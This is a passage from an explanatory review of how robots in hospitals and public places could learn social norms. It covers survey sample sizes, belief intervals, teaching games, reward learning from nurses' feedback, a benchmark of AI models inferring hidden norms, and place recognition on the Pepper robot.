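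The model also treats disagreement as ignorance, which is a more serious problem for a robot. Suppose that 3 of the 30 people on a ward are cleaners, who share most of the ward's norms but have a few of their own about wet floors and closed doors. The first eigenvalue would probably still be much larger than the second, and the cleaners would appear less competent than the nurses. Their answers would then count for less, even on the questions about floors. The designer could test whether the cleaners are guessing or following their own norms by checking how often the three match each other on the questions where they differ from everybody else.

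## How many people must be asked?

Suppose 30 nurses from a large hospital list the norms of their work and then answer yes-or-no questions about them. At least one of them will almost certainly mention any given norm that a fifth of the nursing staff would list. But if 24 of the 30 endorse a norm, support among all the nurses could be as low as two thirds or as high as 94%. A designer therefore has to decide what the survey is for before choosing its size, because 30 people are plenty for finding norms but rather few for measuring support.

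### Hearing of a norm at least once

If a share p of the community would list a norm, each person fails to mention it with probability 1 − p. The chance that at least one of n people mentions it is therefore:

P(heard) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is 0.2, the chance that 14 people all leave the norm out is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, so the chance that at least one mentions it is about 96%. With 13 people, that chance is just under 95%. Some of the shares below come from the free lists that Sarathy and colleagues collected.

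| Share who would list the norm | Example | People needed for a 95% chance of hearing it |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | Reading in a library | 2 |
| 32% | Being quiet in a library | 8 |
| 27% | Looking at birds on a jogging path | 10 |
| 20% | | 14 |
| 10% | | 29 |
| 5% | | 59 |
| 1% | | 299 |

These numbers apply to one norm at a time. If a ward has 20 norms that a fifth of the staff would each list, interviews with 14 people will miss about one norm on average, and the chance of hearing all 20 is only about 41%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 27 people. Both percentages assume that mentioning one norm doesn't affect whether a person mentions another. A designer might also want to hear a norm from two people before taking it seriously, in case the first was describing a private habit. For a single norm with p = 0.2, a 95% chance of that takes 22 people.

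p is the share of people who would list a norm, which is often much smaller than the share who accept it. Better questions can therefore raise p and reduce the number of respondents needed. If a follow-up question raises p from 20% to 40%, six people are enough instead of 14.

### Stopping when nothing new comes up

Many interviewers continue until new interviews add little or nothing, a point they call saturation, rather than calculating a number in advance. Weller, Vickers and colleagues (2018), in *Open-ended interview questions and saturation*, tested this rule on 28 sets of free lists from 1,147 interviews, on topics ranging from fruit to the things mothers do. They defined saturation as the point where one more person would add less than one new item, and fitted a statistical model to each set to estimate when that would happen.

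The median was 75 people, and the numbers ranged from 15 for fruit to 194 for industries. Only five sets reached saturation with the people interviewed, so most of these numbers are extrapolations. Allowing up to two new items per person still gave a median of 50.

The lists of what makes a good team player were probably the most like lists of norms. The 36 respondents gave about six answers each, roughly as many as people gave per scene in the norm generation task, but they produced 136 different items in total. The model's estimate for saturation was 189 people. Norms for a familiar place should require fewer people, since people agree on them more. On average, 77% of people gave the most common prescription for a scene, while only 31% of respondents gave the most common answer about team players.

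When the researchers cut every list to its first three answers, the median fell from 75 people to 16. The shorter lists contained less information, so new items stopped appearing sooner. An interviewer who lets people stop after three answers will therefore reach saturation quickly and may wrongly conclude that the ward has few norms.

Weller and colleagues suggest trying to collect the most common items rather than every item. They counted an item as common if at least 20% of a set's first 20 respondents mentioned it. In 26 of the 28 sets, the first 10 full lists contained at least 95% of the common items. With only three answers per person, 10 lists contained an average of 53% of them.

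The 95% overstates how well 10 new people would do, because the 10 people were among the 20 whose answers defined the common items. If exactly four of the 20 people mention an item, and the lists are in random order, there is only a 4% chance that the first 10 lists all miss it. Ten new people would have an 89% chance of mentioning an item that 20% of the community would list. The contrast with the shortened lists is still large, and is a good reason to press each nurse for more answers before recruiting another.

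Studies of ordinary interviews often report smaller numbers. According to *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies*, a review of qualitative health research, one team found no new themes after the 12th of 60 interviews with a fairly uniform group, and another stopped finding them at the 17th. Finding themes that cut across several sites took 20 to 40 interviews. But a theme is usually broader than a norm. The single theme "respect for patients" could include knocking, lowering one's voice and closing the curtain, each of which a robot has to learn separately.

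The review also describes a stopping rule in which researchers hold perhaps 10 interviews, then stop once three more in a row yield nothing new. This rule can miss norms. If one with p = 0.2 is still missing, there is a 51% chance that none of the next three people will mention it. Stopping a little early may not matter much, since *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* found some support for accepting near saturation. It also warns that more interviews may be needed with people who know less about the topic, which would apply more to a ward's visitors than to its nurses.

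### Estimating how many people endorse a norm

Once a norm is on the list, the designer may want to know what share of the community endorses it. If a share q of a random sample says yes, the usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n)

In about 95% of samples, the true share lies within this margin of the sample's share. If 24 of 30 nurses say yes, q is 0.8 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.16/30) = 0.14, or 14 percentage points, so the estimate runs from 66% to 94%. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin requires asking four times as many people, in this case 120. A margin of five points requires 246 people.

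Whether 14 points is good enough depends on the decision. If the robot will adopt any norm that most nurses endorse, 80% support among 30 people is enough. With 55% support, it would take about 380 people to be confident that the supporters are a majority. Surveying that many would seldom be worthwhile, because a survey of 30 would already have shown that the nurses are far from unanimous, and a slim majority is a weak basis for a robot's behaviour.

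The formula fails when everyone in the sample agrees, because it gives a margin of zero. The formula for hearing a norm works here instead. If 9.5% of nurses disagreed with a norm, 30 nurses chosen at random would still have a 5% chance of all endorsing it. So even when a sample of 30 is unanimous, almost one in ten of all nurses could disagree.

Many communities that a robot will join are small, which reduces the number of people who must be asked. If a ward has only 40 staff and 30 of them answer, only the other 10 answers are unknown. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the margin of error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the community and n is the number who answer. Here the factor is √(10/39), or about 0.5, which cuts the margin from 14 points to 7. Asking all 40 would remove the sampling error.

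### Getting a reliable average for strength

For the strength of a norm, the designer needs an average rating. Malle found intraclass correlations (ICCs) of around 0.54 in several of his studies of strength words. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of n people's ratings:

R = (n × ICC)/(1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.54 and 10 raters, R is 5.4/5.86, or 0.92. If two separate groups of 10 rated the same words, their averages should correlate at about 0.92. Reaching 0.95 takes 17 raters, and 0.99 takes 85, so each extra rater soon adds little. A lower ICC means more raters are needed. In the study where prescriptions had an ICC of only 0.35, 10 raters would have given a reliability of 0.84, and reaching 0.95 would have taken 36.

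The ICCs come from ratings of words such as "forbidden", and nobody knows whether nurses would agree as much about actions on a ward. A pilot survey with 10 or 15 people would give a rough ICC to put into the formula.

High reliability is enough to rank norms that differ widely in strength, but each average can still be imprecise. If ratings of one norm on a scale from 0 to 9 have a standard deviation of 2, as in a typical cell of the US survey of everyday behaviour, the average from 17 raters has a margin of error of about one point either way. Reducing this to half a point takes 62 raters.

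### Finding the community's shared answer

The cultural consensus model, which weights respondents by how much they seem to know, often needs fewer people than any of these calculations suggest. Romney and colleagues calculated the fewest people needed to answer yes-or-no questions, given the respondents' average competence (the share of answers that they know without guessing). With the numbers below, the inferred answers to at least 95% of the questions reach the chosen probability of being right.

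| Required probability | Competence 0.5 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.7 | Competence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 17 | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| 99% | 23 | 14 | 9 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 29 | 17 | 10 | 8 |

A designer can estimate average competence from a pilot survey. For yes-or-no questions, the average correlation between respondents is roughly the square of their average competence, so a correlation of 0.49 corresponds to a competence of about 0.7. If the correlation is much below 0.3, the respondents probably don't share one set of answers and the table doesn't apply.

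Romney and colleagues warn against taking the table too literally, partly because adding a person can reduce the share of questions that get settled. With a competence of 0.7, an answer needs a lead of three votes to have a 99% probability of being correct. Seven people can produce that lead by splitting five to two. Eight people need a split of at least six to two, because their lead is always even. Seven people would therefore settle about 93% of the questions and eight only about 89%.

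The numbers are low because the model only chooses between two answers and assumes that one is correct for everybody. Specialists in psychological testing, who try to measure finer differences, often recommend at least 300 people. Nine nurses may be enough to establish that their ward forbids visitors' phone calls. But if the designer wants to know what share of nurses would object to a call, an estimate of 80% based on nine people has a margin of error of 26 percentage points.

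### What researchers have settled for

Sarathy's team tested its learning algorithm on the answers of 30 people per context. That is enough to detect large differences, such as that between running in a library and running on a jogging path. But when opinion in both places is fairly evenly divided, a gap of less than about 25 percentage points could be due to chance. The researchers also ran the algorithm through the same answers repeatedly and got very similar estimates, but this repetition doesn't reduce the error from asking only 30 people.

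Although 555 people took part in the US survey, Strimling and colleagues had only about 40 ratings for each combination of behaviour and situation. A robot that needs the norm for one behaviour in one place would therefore have to rely on about 40 ratings. With that many, the margin of error is typically 0.6 points on the scale from 0 to 9, and about one point where people disagreed most.

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers 25,422 people in 90 societies, an average of about 280 per society. Some combinations of society and norm had so few answers that researchers who later used the data checked whether their results held without those combinations.

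### More of the wrong people

All these formulas assume a random sample of the right community. Suppose 80% of a ward's nurses think visitors should not take phone calls, but only 50% of online survey workers agree. A survey of 30 online workers would give an estimate of about 50%, with a margin of error of 18 points. Surveying 3,000 would shrink the margin to under two points, but the estimate would still be about 30 points too low, and the narrower margin would make the wrong answer look certain.

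In this example, asking two nurses chosen at random would be better than asking any number of online workers. The nurses' answers would be off by 26 points on average, compared with 30 for the online workers. A designer who cannot reach many nurses should therefore ask the few who are available before paying for a large online panel.

Most respondents in the 90-society survey were university students, who may follow different norms from older or less educated people. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared the students' averages with those of the full samples in 54 societies and found a correlation of 0.98. However, the full samples consisted mostly of those same students, so the comparison can't rule out such a difference.

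Even within the right community, each additional respondent adds less information if people's answers are similar. Nurses on the same team learn from each other and tend to answer alike. If 30 nurses come from five teams of six, and answers within a team correlate at 0.2, the sample is only as informative as 30/(1 + 5 × 0.2) = 15 nurses chosen independently. Asking a few people from every team is therefore better than asking everyone on a few teams.

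### Comparing groups

If the designer suspects that day and night staff have different norms, 30 respondents become two groups of 15. At 80% support in each group, the margin for the difference between them is 29 points, so the survey would detect only a very large gap. Reducing that margin to 14 points takes 60 people on each shift, or 120 in all, four times as many as a single group needs for the same margin. Even then, the survey would miss a real gap of 14 points about half the time.

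Finding out whether the gap between shifts is larger on one ward than on another takes another fourfold increase, to 480 people in four groups of 120. Unfortunately, this kind of question often matters for norms that depend on the setting.

Comparing groups on more norms produces more false alarms. If two shifts have identical norms and a designer compares them on 40 questions, about two questions will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance. The designer can reduce this risk by choosing a few suspected differences in advance, or by checking any surprising ones with new respondents. If a group is tiny, such as the three cleaners on a ward of 30, the designer should ask all of them and keep their answers separate.

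### Asking a language model instead

Having a language model predict the answers would be much cheaper, and for American customs it works surprisingly well. In a second test by Strimling's team, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the US averages than 98.7% of the participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96.0%. Individuals are fairly easy to beat, however, since one person's rating is typically about three times as far from the community's average as the average of 10 people's ratings. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so consulting several of them adds less than asking several independent people. Models are much worse at predicting how societies differ. Eriksson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 90-society survey, and all four predicted differences that were on average less than half the measured size. They were also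 poor at predicting which societies would accept a given behaviour more, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33 between predicted and actual ratings. Prompts in the local language helped only modestly. A single ward's habits are probably even harder to learn from text than a country's, so the staff still have to answer the questions, though a model may be useful for drafting them.

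## How can a machine learn norms from people's answers?

Suppose a robot asks three nurses whether visitors may eat on the ward, and two say yes. It could store the share, 0.67, but it would store the same number if 200 of 300 nurses had said yes. A stored value of 0.5 would be even less informative, since it could mean that the nurses are evenly split or that the robot has no information. An early algorithm by Sarathy and colleagues for learning norms from such answers deals with this problem by keeping two numbers for each norm.

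### Belief and plausibility

The two numbers come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical treatment of incomplete evidence. Belief is the weight of the evidence for the norm, and plausibility is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. If the evidence for a ban on talking has a weight of 0.3 and the evidence against it has a weight of 0.4, the robot stores the interval [0.3, 0.6]. The gap of 0.3 is weight that the robot has not yet assigned to either side. A robot with no evidence stores [0, 1].

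Each new answer moves both ends of the interval:

new belief = p₁ × old belief + p₂ × belief given the answer

new plausibility = p₁ × old plausibility + p₂ × plausibility given the answer

Here p₁ is the weight of what the robot has already learned, and p₂ is the weight of the new answer. In a simple example, p₁ is 0.8, p₂ is 0.2, and the last term in both lines is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

| Answer | Belief | Plausibility | Width of the interval |
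|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 0.20 | 1 | 0.80 |
| No | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Yes | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

After the no, for example, belief is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16.

Every answer, yes or no, multiplies the width by 0.8. Three yeses in a row would give [0.49, 1], which has the same width as the last interval in the table. In this simplified version, the width therefore depends only on how many people have answered, while disagreement affects the interval's position. A narrow interval near 0.5 means that people are split, and a wide interval means that few people have answered.

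Sarathy's team describe the algorithm in similar terms, with the width showing the amount of support for a norm and the centre showing agreement. However, in discussing their results, they attribute the uncertainty that remains after 30 people's answers to imperfect agreement. With the weights above, the width would be about 0.001 even if those 30 people were evenly split. The team show the same confusion in their invented library examples, where they call the interval for a duty to talk, [0, 0.3], tight and the interval for a ban on talking, [0.3, 0.6], wider, although both are 0.3 wide.

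The simplification is close to the published algorithm. For a person who has answered every question, the published formula also gives 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, except where it would divide zero by zero, a case the researchers don't discuss. The width would still not measure disagreement if the robot trusted people less. If it trusted each answer only 90%, a yes would count as [0.9, 1] and a no as [0, 0.1], so the width would settle at 0.1 whatever people said.

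Fixed weights also favour whoever answers last. If the earlier result gets a weight of 0.8 and each new answer gets 0.2, the last 10 of 30 respondents account for 89% of the final result. But the algorithm sets new weights for each answer, so a designer could make every answer count equally by giving the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and so on. If 24 of 30 nurses said yes, the final interval would then be [0.77, 0.81], whatever order they answered in. This is far narrower than the margin of error for 30 answers, so a robot that treated the interval as a margin of error would greatly overestimate the precision of its result.

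### Thirty people, two scenes

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 people's answers from the norm recognition task, using only the question about what is allowed. They chose six actions for the library and six for the jogging path. Four of these (running, sitting, walking and washing hands) were the same in both scenes, so that the algorithm had to learn different values for the same action. Its estimates approached the percentages of participants who had said yes, with running clearly permitted on the path and clearly not permitted in the library.

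This is a modest test. Anyone could calculate the percentages directly from the same answers. The algorithm was also bound to distinguish the two kinds of running, because it learned each scene separately. The researchers did not check whether the estimates predicted new people's answers, and the algorithm cannot infer the norms of a new scene from those of a familiar one.

The algorithm could also struggle with longer lists, because it treats every possible pattern of answers as a separate hypothesis. Six yes-or-no questions have 64 patterns, 14 have 16,384, and 40 have more than a trillion.

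The interval is more useful for combining answers with other kinds of evidence. Suppose a robot in a library sees somebody eating and then reads a sign that bans food. If it gives the eater a weight of 0.1, its interval for "eating is allowed" becomes [0.1, 1]. Giving the sign a weight of 0.6 then changes the interval to [0.04, 0.40], so the robot will probably not conclude that eating is allowed. Somebody still has to choose these weights, and the researchers weighted all 30 of their respondents equally.

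In this example the robot treats what one person does as evidence of what is allowed, which mixes descriptive and injunctive norms. Olson and Forbus, who also use Dempster-Shafer theory, avoid this by recording how people evaluate an action separately from how common it is. Seeing the person eat would then be evidence of how common eating is, and the sign would be evidence of whether it is allowed. They prefer the theory partly because it doesn't require a starting probability for each norm, and it is hard to see where a designer would get one.

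### The starting norm base

A robot needs more than an interval for each norm to decide what to do. Malle and colleagues (2020) propose storing the norms in a starting norm base with three dimensions: contexts, actions and strength. The example below uses invented strengths for a robot that delivers medication.

| Action | Hallway | Patient's room | Staff break room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be quiet | +0.3 | +0.8 | |
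| Announce yourself | | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Stop in the doorway | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.4 |

Each column lists the norms for one context, and an empty cell means that the action is irrelevant there. When the robot moves from the hallway into a patient's room, it switches to a different column and can ignore the rest of the table.

Norms can also interfere with the robot's task. Malle's team suggest treating efficiency as one more norm, with a strength of 0.3 for instance, so that the robot can compare it with the others. If visitors are blocking the way to the bed, the robot could wait in the hallway, which is inefficient and carries a penalty of 0.3, or stop in the doorway, which carries a penalty of 0.7, so it should wait. The robot gets no credit for following norms, because it could otherwise collect unlimited credit for things like not crashing into objects.

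Scoring a plan by adding up the strengths of the norms it breaks is risky. Three breaches of norms with a strength of 0.3 would add up to 0.9, more than one breach of the norm to be quiet in a patient's room. We don't know whether nurses would agree, and the evidence on strength words supports their order much better than the distances between them. A more cautious robot could compare plans by the strongest norm each one breaks, and consider weaker norms only to settle a tie. Malle and colleagues also allow for a strength threshold at which the robot must consult a supervisor before trading one norm off against another.

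### Correcting the robot in a game

The base will contain mistakes, so Malle and colleagues (2020) propose the teaching game. In the first, text-only version, the teacher tells the robot that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take medication to Ms Jones's room. The robot proposes what it would do, and the teacher can correct three kinds of error.

The robot may have the wrong context. If it plans as though Ms Jones were alone when a doctor is with her, the teacher names the right context and perhaps points out the feature that identifies it. The robot may also be missing a norm. If it doesn't know that it must get the chief physician's permission before picking up pain medication, the teacher adds that action to the norm set. Or the robot may have the right norms but the wrong strengths. If it goes straight in because the door is open, when it should have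 announced itself first, the teacher says that announcing itself matters more, and the robot adjusts the strengths but keeps both actions.

That last correction only means that announcing should have a higher strength than entering. If entering has a strength of 0.5 and announcing 0.4, any value above 0.5 for announcing would satisfy the teacher. A strength word such as "required" would narrow the range.

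The robot also has to identify which kind of error the teacher is correcting. "Don't go in yet" could mean that a doctor is in the room, that the robot has forgotten a norm, or that it has put two norms in the wrong order. A robot that guesses wrong might correct its behaviour with Ms Jones but then wait unnecessarily outside every other room. The first version of the game prevents this by having teachers choose from fixed types of correction. Malle's team plan to let teachers speak freely in later versions, and the robot will then have to work out what they mean.

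The game should be particularly good for teaching prohibitions. People seldom list these, but the robot may propose a forbidden action and so remind the teacher that it is forbidden.

### How people choose to teach

In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, Chi and Malle (2023) studied how people teach by having participants train a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. When the robot proposed an action, the participant could instruct it or evaluate the proposal. Most teaching algorithms had accepted only one of these methods, but 89.5% of the participants used both. Their choice depended on how difficult the task was, what the robot had just done and how much it had learned. A conference poster, *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), reports that the choice also depended on the teacher's growing trust in the robot.

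*On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) reports a similar pattern in people who had to choose between correcting an action and giving a simple positive or negative signal. They mostly corrected the robot when it made an error and evaluated it when it succeeded. This makes sense, because praise is enough to tell the robot to carry on, but criticism doesn't tell it what to do instead. An algorithm can therefore learn from which kind of feedback a person chooses. If a nurse starts giving instructions again after a run of evaluations, the robot has probably done something wrong, even if she doesn't say so.

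*Teaching is a Process* (2026) sorts people's intuitive teaching signals into five clusters, including evaluation, demonstration, corrective advice on what the robot has just tried, and deliberate watching. A teacher may watch silently to let the robot become more independent or to test whether it has learned. A robot that treats every silence as approval could therefore learn a mistake when the teacher is only waiting to see whether it will correct itself.

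Teaching a robot also affects how much people trust it. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual healthcare robot interactively or only to supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. The teachers lost less trust during the early mistakes than the supervisors did, and came to trust the robot more on additional tasks. They also took more of the credit for its improvement, even when it learned slowly.

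The experimenters controlled the robot's performance, so at least some of that credit seems misplaced. This matters for Malle and colleagues' (2020) plan to put a robot to work on the ward once it has proved reliable and users trust it. If taking part in the training itself raises trust, the trainers' trust is a poor second check on reliability. It would be safer to ask nurses who had no part in the training whether they trust the robot, after showing them its record of mistakes. Brown University lists a later paper by the same two researchers, *Teaching Methods Shape Expectations, but Performance Determines Human Trust in Robot Learners* (2025), whose title gives performance the larger role.

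### Learning from instruction and evaluation together

If people switch between instructing and evaluating, the algorithm has to combine the two. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback*, Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues (2022) do this by having the robot learn a reward function, which gives each kind of place a value. The robot uses these values to work out how good each possible step would be in the long run, and is more likely to take better steps.

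Suppose the robot can reach Ms Jones by the corridor or by cutting through an occupied room, and it currently cuts through with a probability of 0.7. If the teacher instructs it to take the corridor, the algorithm changes the values of the places to make the corridor more likely. It records every instruction and searches for values that make all of them together as probable as possible.

An evaluation is a score f for the step the robot has just taken. The algorithm then tries to reduce this quantity:

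loss = −f × log(probability of the step)

If the robot cuts through the room and the teacher gives it −2, the loss is 2 × log(0.7), or −0.71. Lowering the step's probability to 0.4 would reduce the loss to −1.83, so the algorithm makes the step less likely by reducing the value of occupied rooms. With a positive score, it would make the step more likely. Both kinds of teaching change the value of a type of place, so one lesson also affects what the robot does in other places of that type.

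The researchers tested the method in a simulated world of 5 by 10 squares in five colours. The robot had to reach a square of one colour and avoid prohibited squares, which stood for forbidden rooms. The teachers were also programs. Some judged each step by its long-term consequences, assuming that the robot would keep behaving as it currently did. With these teachers, a robot that gave much weight to future rewards reached the goal but broke many norms, while one that gave them little weight broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal.

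The robot learned much better from teachers who judged only its latest step, assumed it would behave ideally from then on, and gave an extra penalty for entering a prohibited square. Hsiung's team think this is because the robot treats every score as feedback on what it has just done. Someone training such a robot should therefore ask nurses whether its last step was all right, not whether things are going well overall.

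Mixing this kind of evaluation with instruction also worked. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to help the robot reach its goal, but the mixture made only a modest difference. The best compromise was 70% instruction and 30% evaluation. That ratio may not be the best for human teachers, because the programs chose between the two methods at random, whereas people choose according to how the robot is doing. A robot might learn faster from people for that reason, as the researchers hope, or more slowly because people are less consistent than programs.

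In a follow-up, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, Rosen, Hsiung and colleagues (2022) let teachers comment on which rooms the robot may enter instead of on each step inside a room. The robot learned faster and performed better. Commenting on rooms is also closer to how people express norms, since a nurse would say "stay out of the isolation room" rather than criticise each step of the robot's route.

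The method departs from what the Brown group had argued two years earlier. In the 2020 proposal, Malle and colleagues advised against measuring norms in units of reward. They pointed out that saving energy has a measurable benefit that stays the same, while the value of following a norm is often symbolic and can change. They also wanted norms to give value to actions themselves, whatever the result. Delivering bad news politely or bluntly has the same result, the news is delivered, so a robot that values only results would value both actions equally.

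A reward for avoiding certain squares cannot express that difference either. It suits norms about where to go, the only kind the grid contains. To follow "be quiet unless the patient asks a question", the robot would need a much more detailed description of its situation, including what it and the patient have just said.

Combining different kinds of feedback could cause another problem. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, point out that each kind may inform the others but may also have its own biases. For example, if nurses are too polite to give a robot low scores but correct it freely, it will learn a more lenient norm from their scores than from their corrections.

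### Can current models pick up unfamiliar norms?

All these methods depend on people who answer questions or agree to teach. A robot will also meet norms that nobody has told it about, and *NormGym*, the test with 50 arbitrary norms, measures how well today's AI models handle them. The model controls a newcomer to a simulated place, such as a café, where 5 to 9 other characters follow the same hidden norm most of the time. Whoever breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm while doing its own tasks.

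The newcomer then has to act on its final belief about the norm in new situations, and it cannot revise that belief. An attempt succeeds only if the newcomer completes its task without violating the norm, and the shortest route always violates it.

| Type of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol when told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Stay out of a marked zone | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
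| Procedure | Move only on certain turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation | Fill the seats in a set order | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Claude Opus 5 did best of the models tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0%. The tasks were easy apart from the norms, since Opus 5 completed 95.7% of them if violations are ignored. Opus 5 did almost as well in a different layout (51.3%), so it had usually learned something more general than which squares to avoid. The human figures overstate how well people do, because fifty people each attempted two of 25 norms and only the best performance on each norm was counted.

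The models learned mostly from their own violations. Their beliefs improved less after seeing others punished, and hardly at all after seeing others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol once came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. It then watched others do so 173 times without punishment, but kept its belief until it received a red cross itself. The simulated newcomers described earlier, which used explicit Bayesian calculation, instead inferred too much from what they watched.

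Most people in the experiment said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. A hospital would want its robots to learn by watching too, because a robot that has to break each norm once to learn it will annoy or endanger somebody every time. Until models improve, it would be better for robots to make these mistakes in a simulation.

Training has not yet solved the problem. *NormGym* trained a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. The most successful exercise combined choosing permitted actions with judging other characters' actions, and raised the success rate from 0% to 13.7%. The model still hardly changed its beliefs when it watched others. Larger models might benefit more from the same training.

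A real ward would be harder in some ways, because disapproval can come late, in private or too subtly for a robot to notice, and because norms can change. But most of a ward's norms have reasons that a model could guess, and a newcomer can ask about them. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its success rate when the researchers told it the norm, so a robot that sees a nurse frown should ask her what it did wrong.

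## How does a robot work out which norms apply where it is?

A robot that has stored a list of norms for each kind of room still has to identify the room it is in from camera images and other signals (recognition), find the norms that belong to that setting (retrieval), and act on them while getting its work done. A bystander may not be able to tell which step failed. If a robot starts vacuuming beside a sleeping patient, a better camera would help only if the robot had misclassified the room as empty. It may instead have no norm about sleeping patients, or it may have the norm but give priority to its cleaning schedule.

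In the 2020 proposal by Malle and colleagues at Brown University, somebody first tells the program what context it is in. The designers later add a module that recognises scenes, first in photographs and then in video.

### A robot that asks about each room

Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, combined place recognition with norm learning on a real robot, a wheeled humanoid called Pepper with a camera in its head. Somebody drove it through ten places at Penn State University: two bathrooms, two classrooms, two libraries, two offices and two kitchens.

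In each place, Pepper turned its head for 20 seconds and recorded video. A neural network already trained on photographs of places converted each image into a long list of numbers, which acts as a position on a map, with similar-looking places close together. The program then grouped these positions into clusters. The first image of a bathroom starts a cluster. If the next image lies within a fixed distance of the cluster's centre, it joins the cluster and shifts the centre slightly. Otherwise it starts a new one. A category can therefore have several clusters, which is useful because the two bathrooms looked very different.

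Pepper then discarded the images and kept only the centre and spread of each cluster. Neural networks tend to forget old categories when they learn new ones, so the program generated artificial examples from the stored clusters and retrained a small classifier on these and the new images.

Pepper used the same fixed distance to judge whether it had seen this kind of place before. An image farther than this from every known cluster should belong to a new category. (The paper says the image should be nearer than the fixed distance, but this contradicts its clustering rule and is presumably a slip.) Pepper then announced its guess, and the experimenter typed in the correct answer.

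Pepper was right about four of the five places that belonged to a new category and four of the five that belonged to a category it already knew. That is 80% in both cases, but with only ten places, the true rate could be between about 44% and 97%. Pepper was also bound to be right about the first place on the route, since a robot that knows no categories can only call a place new.

After learning each place, Pepper asked up to three yes-or-no questions about what was permissible there. It chose the actions to ask about at random from six: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and walking. Ayub and Wagner set the limit at three because more questions would annoy people. Learning a place took about a minute, and the questions took another ten seconds. Pepper stored the answers as belief intervals, like those of Sarathy's team, and treated a single answer as certain.

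Three questions per place were not enough to cover even six actions. Of the 30 combinations of action and category, 6 remained empty, so Pepper never learned whether it may walk in a library. A robot could use its few questions better by asking first about the action it is about to take.

Pepper also learned that it may not "watch" (capture images with its camera) in a bathroom. But it recognised bathrooms by filming them for 20 seconds, so it would have to break the norm to find out that the norm applied. Reading the sign on the door or consulting a floor plan would avoid this problem, both for bathrooms and for rooms where a patient is undressing.

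The experiment tested only part of the task. The experimenter supplied all the answers, based on earlier studies of norms, so Pepper did not learn what the people who use those libraries and kitchens think. The experimenter also corrected every wrong guess about the place, so a recognition error could not cause an answer to be stored under the wrong category. Pepper did not act on anything it had learned, which Ayub and Wagner left for future work.

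### When the robot is unsure where it is

Without an experimenter to correct it, a robot will often be uncertain. Suppose it has entered a room with bookshelves and small tables, and its classifier gives a 70% chance that this is a library and a 30% chance that it is a café. In surveys, 10% of people's judgments permitted loud talk in the library and 90% permitted it in the café. The robot can weight each percentage by the chance that it is in that place:

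0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 90% = 34%

The robot should be careful with this 34%, because it describes neither place. The people in each place largely agree about loud talk, and the robot is unsure only which place it is in, so it should look around again. If a library's readers really were divided, with 34% accepting loud talk, the robot could learn more by asking them. It should therefore track its uncertainty about where it is separately from disagreement among the people there.

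A second observation can tell the robot a lot about where it is. Suppose the robot hears an espresso machine on 60% of visits to a café but on only 2% of visits to a library. If it hears one now, the probability that it is in a café rises from 30% to 93% by Bayes' theorem, and the weighted share of judgments that permit loud talk rises from 34% to 84%.

If the robot has to speak before it can find out more, it should also consider how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose the robot is 70% sure that it is in a library and not a café, and people mind a loud robot in a library four times as much as a quiet one in a café. The expected annoyance is then 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 if it speaks loudly and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 if it speaks quietly. With these weights, the robot should speak loudly only if it is more than 80% sure that it is in a café. Often it can simply choose an action that is acceptable in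 every place it might be.

All of this assumes that guesses the classifier makes with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. A designer would have to check that by comparing the robot's guesses with the correct answers in many rooms.

### Why the name of the room is not enough

A robot that always recognised a patient's room would still not know how to behave in it, because one room can contain several contexts. The robot can go in if the patient is alone, but it should probably wait outside if a doctor is examining her. It also matters whether the patient is asleep, whether she has visitors, whether the curtain is closed and whether it is night. Five such yes-or-no conditions give 32 combinations for one room. Asking 30 nurses about a single action in each combination would mean collecting 960 answers.

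One solution is to collect ratings for a sample of situations and have an algorithm estimate the rest. Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020), in *Mind Your Manners!*, created a dataset called MANNERS-DB for this purpose. They used a game engine to generate 1,000 pictures of a living room with a robot in it, randomly varying the number and positions of adults, children and animals, which way everyone faced, and whether music was playing.

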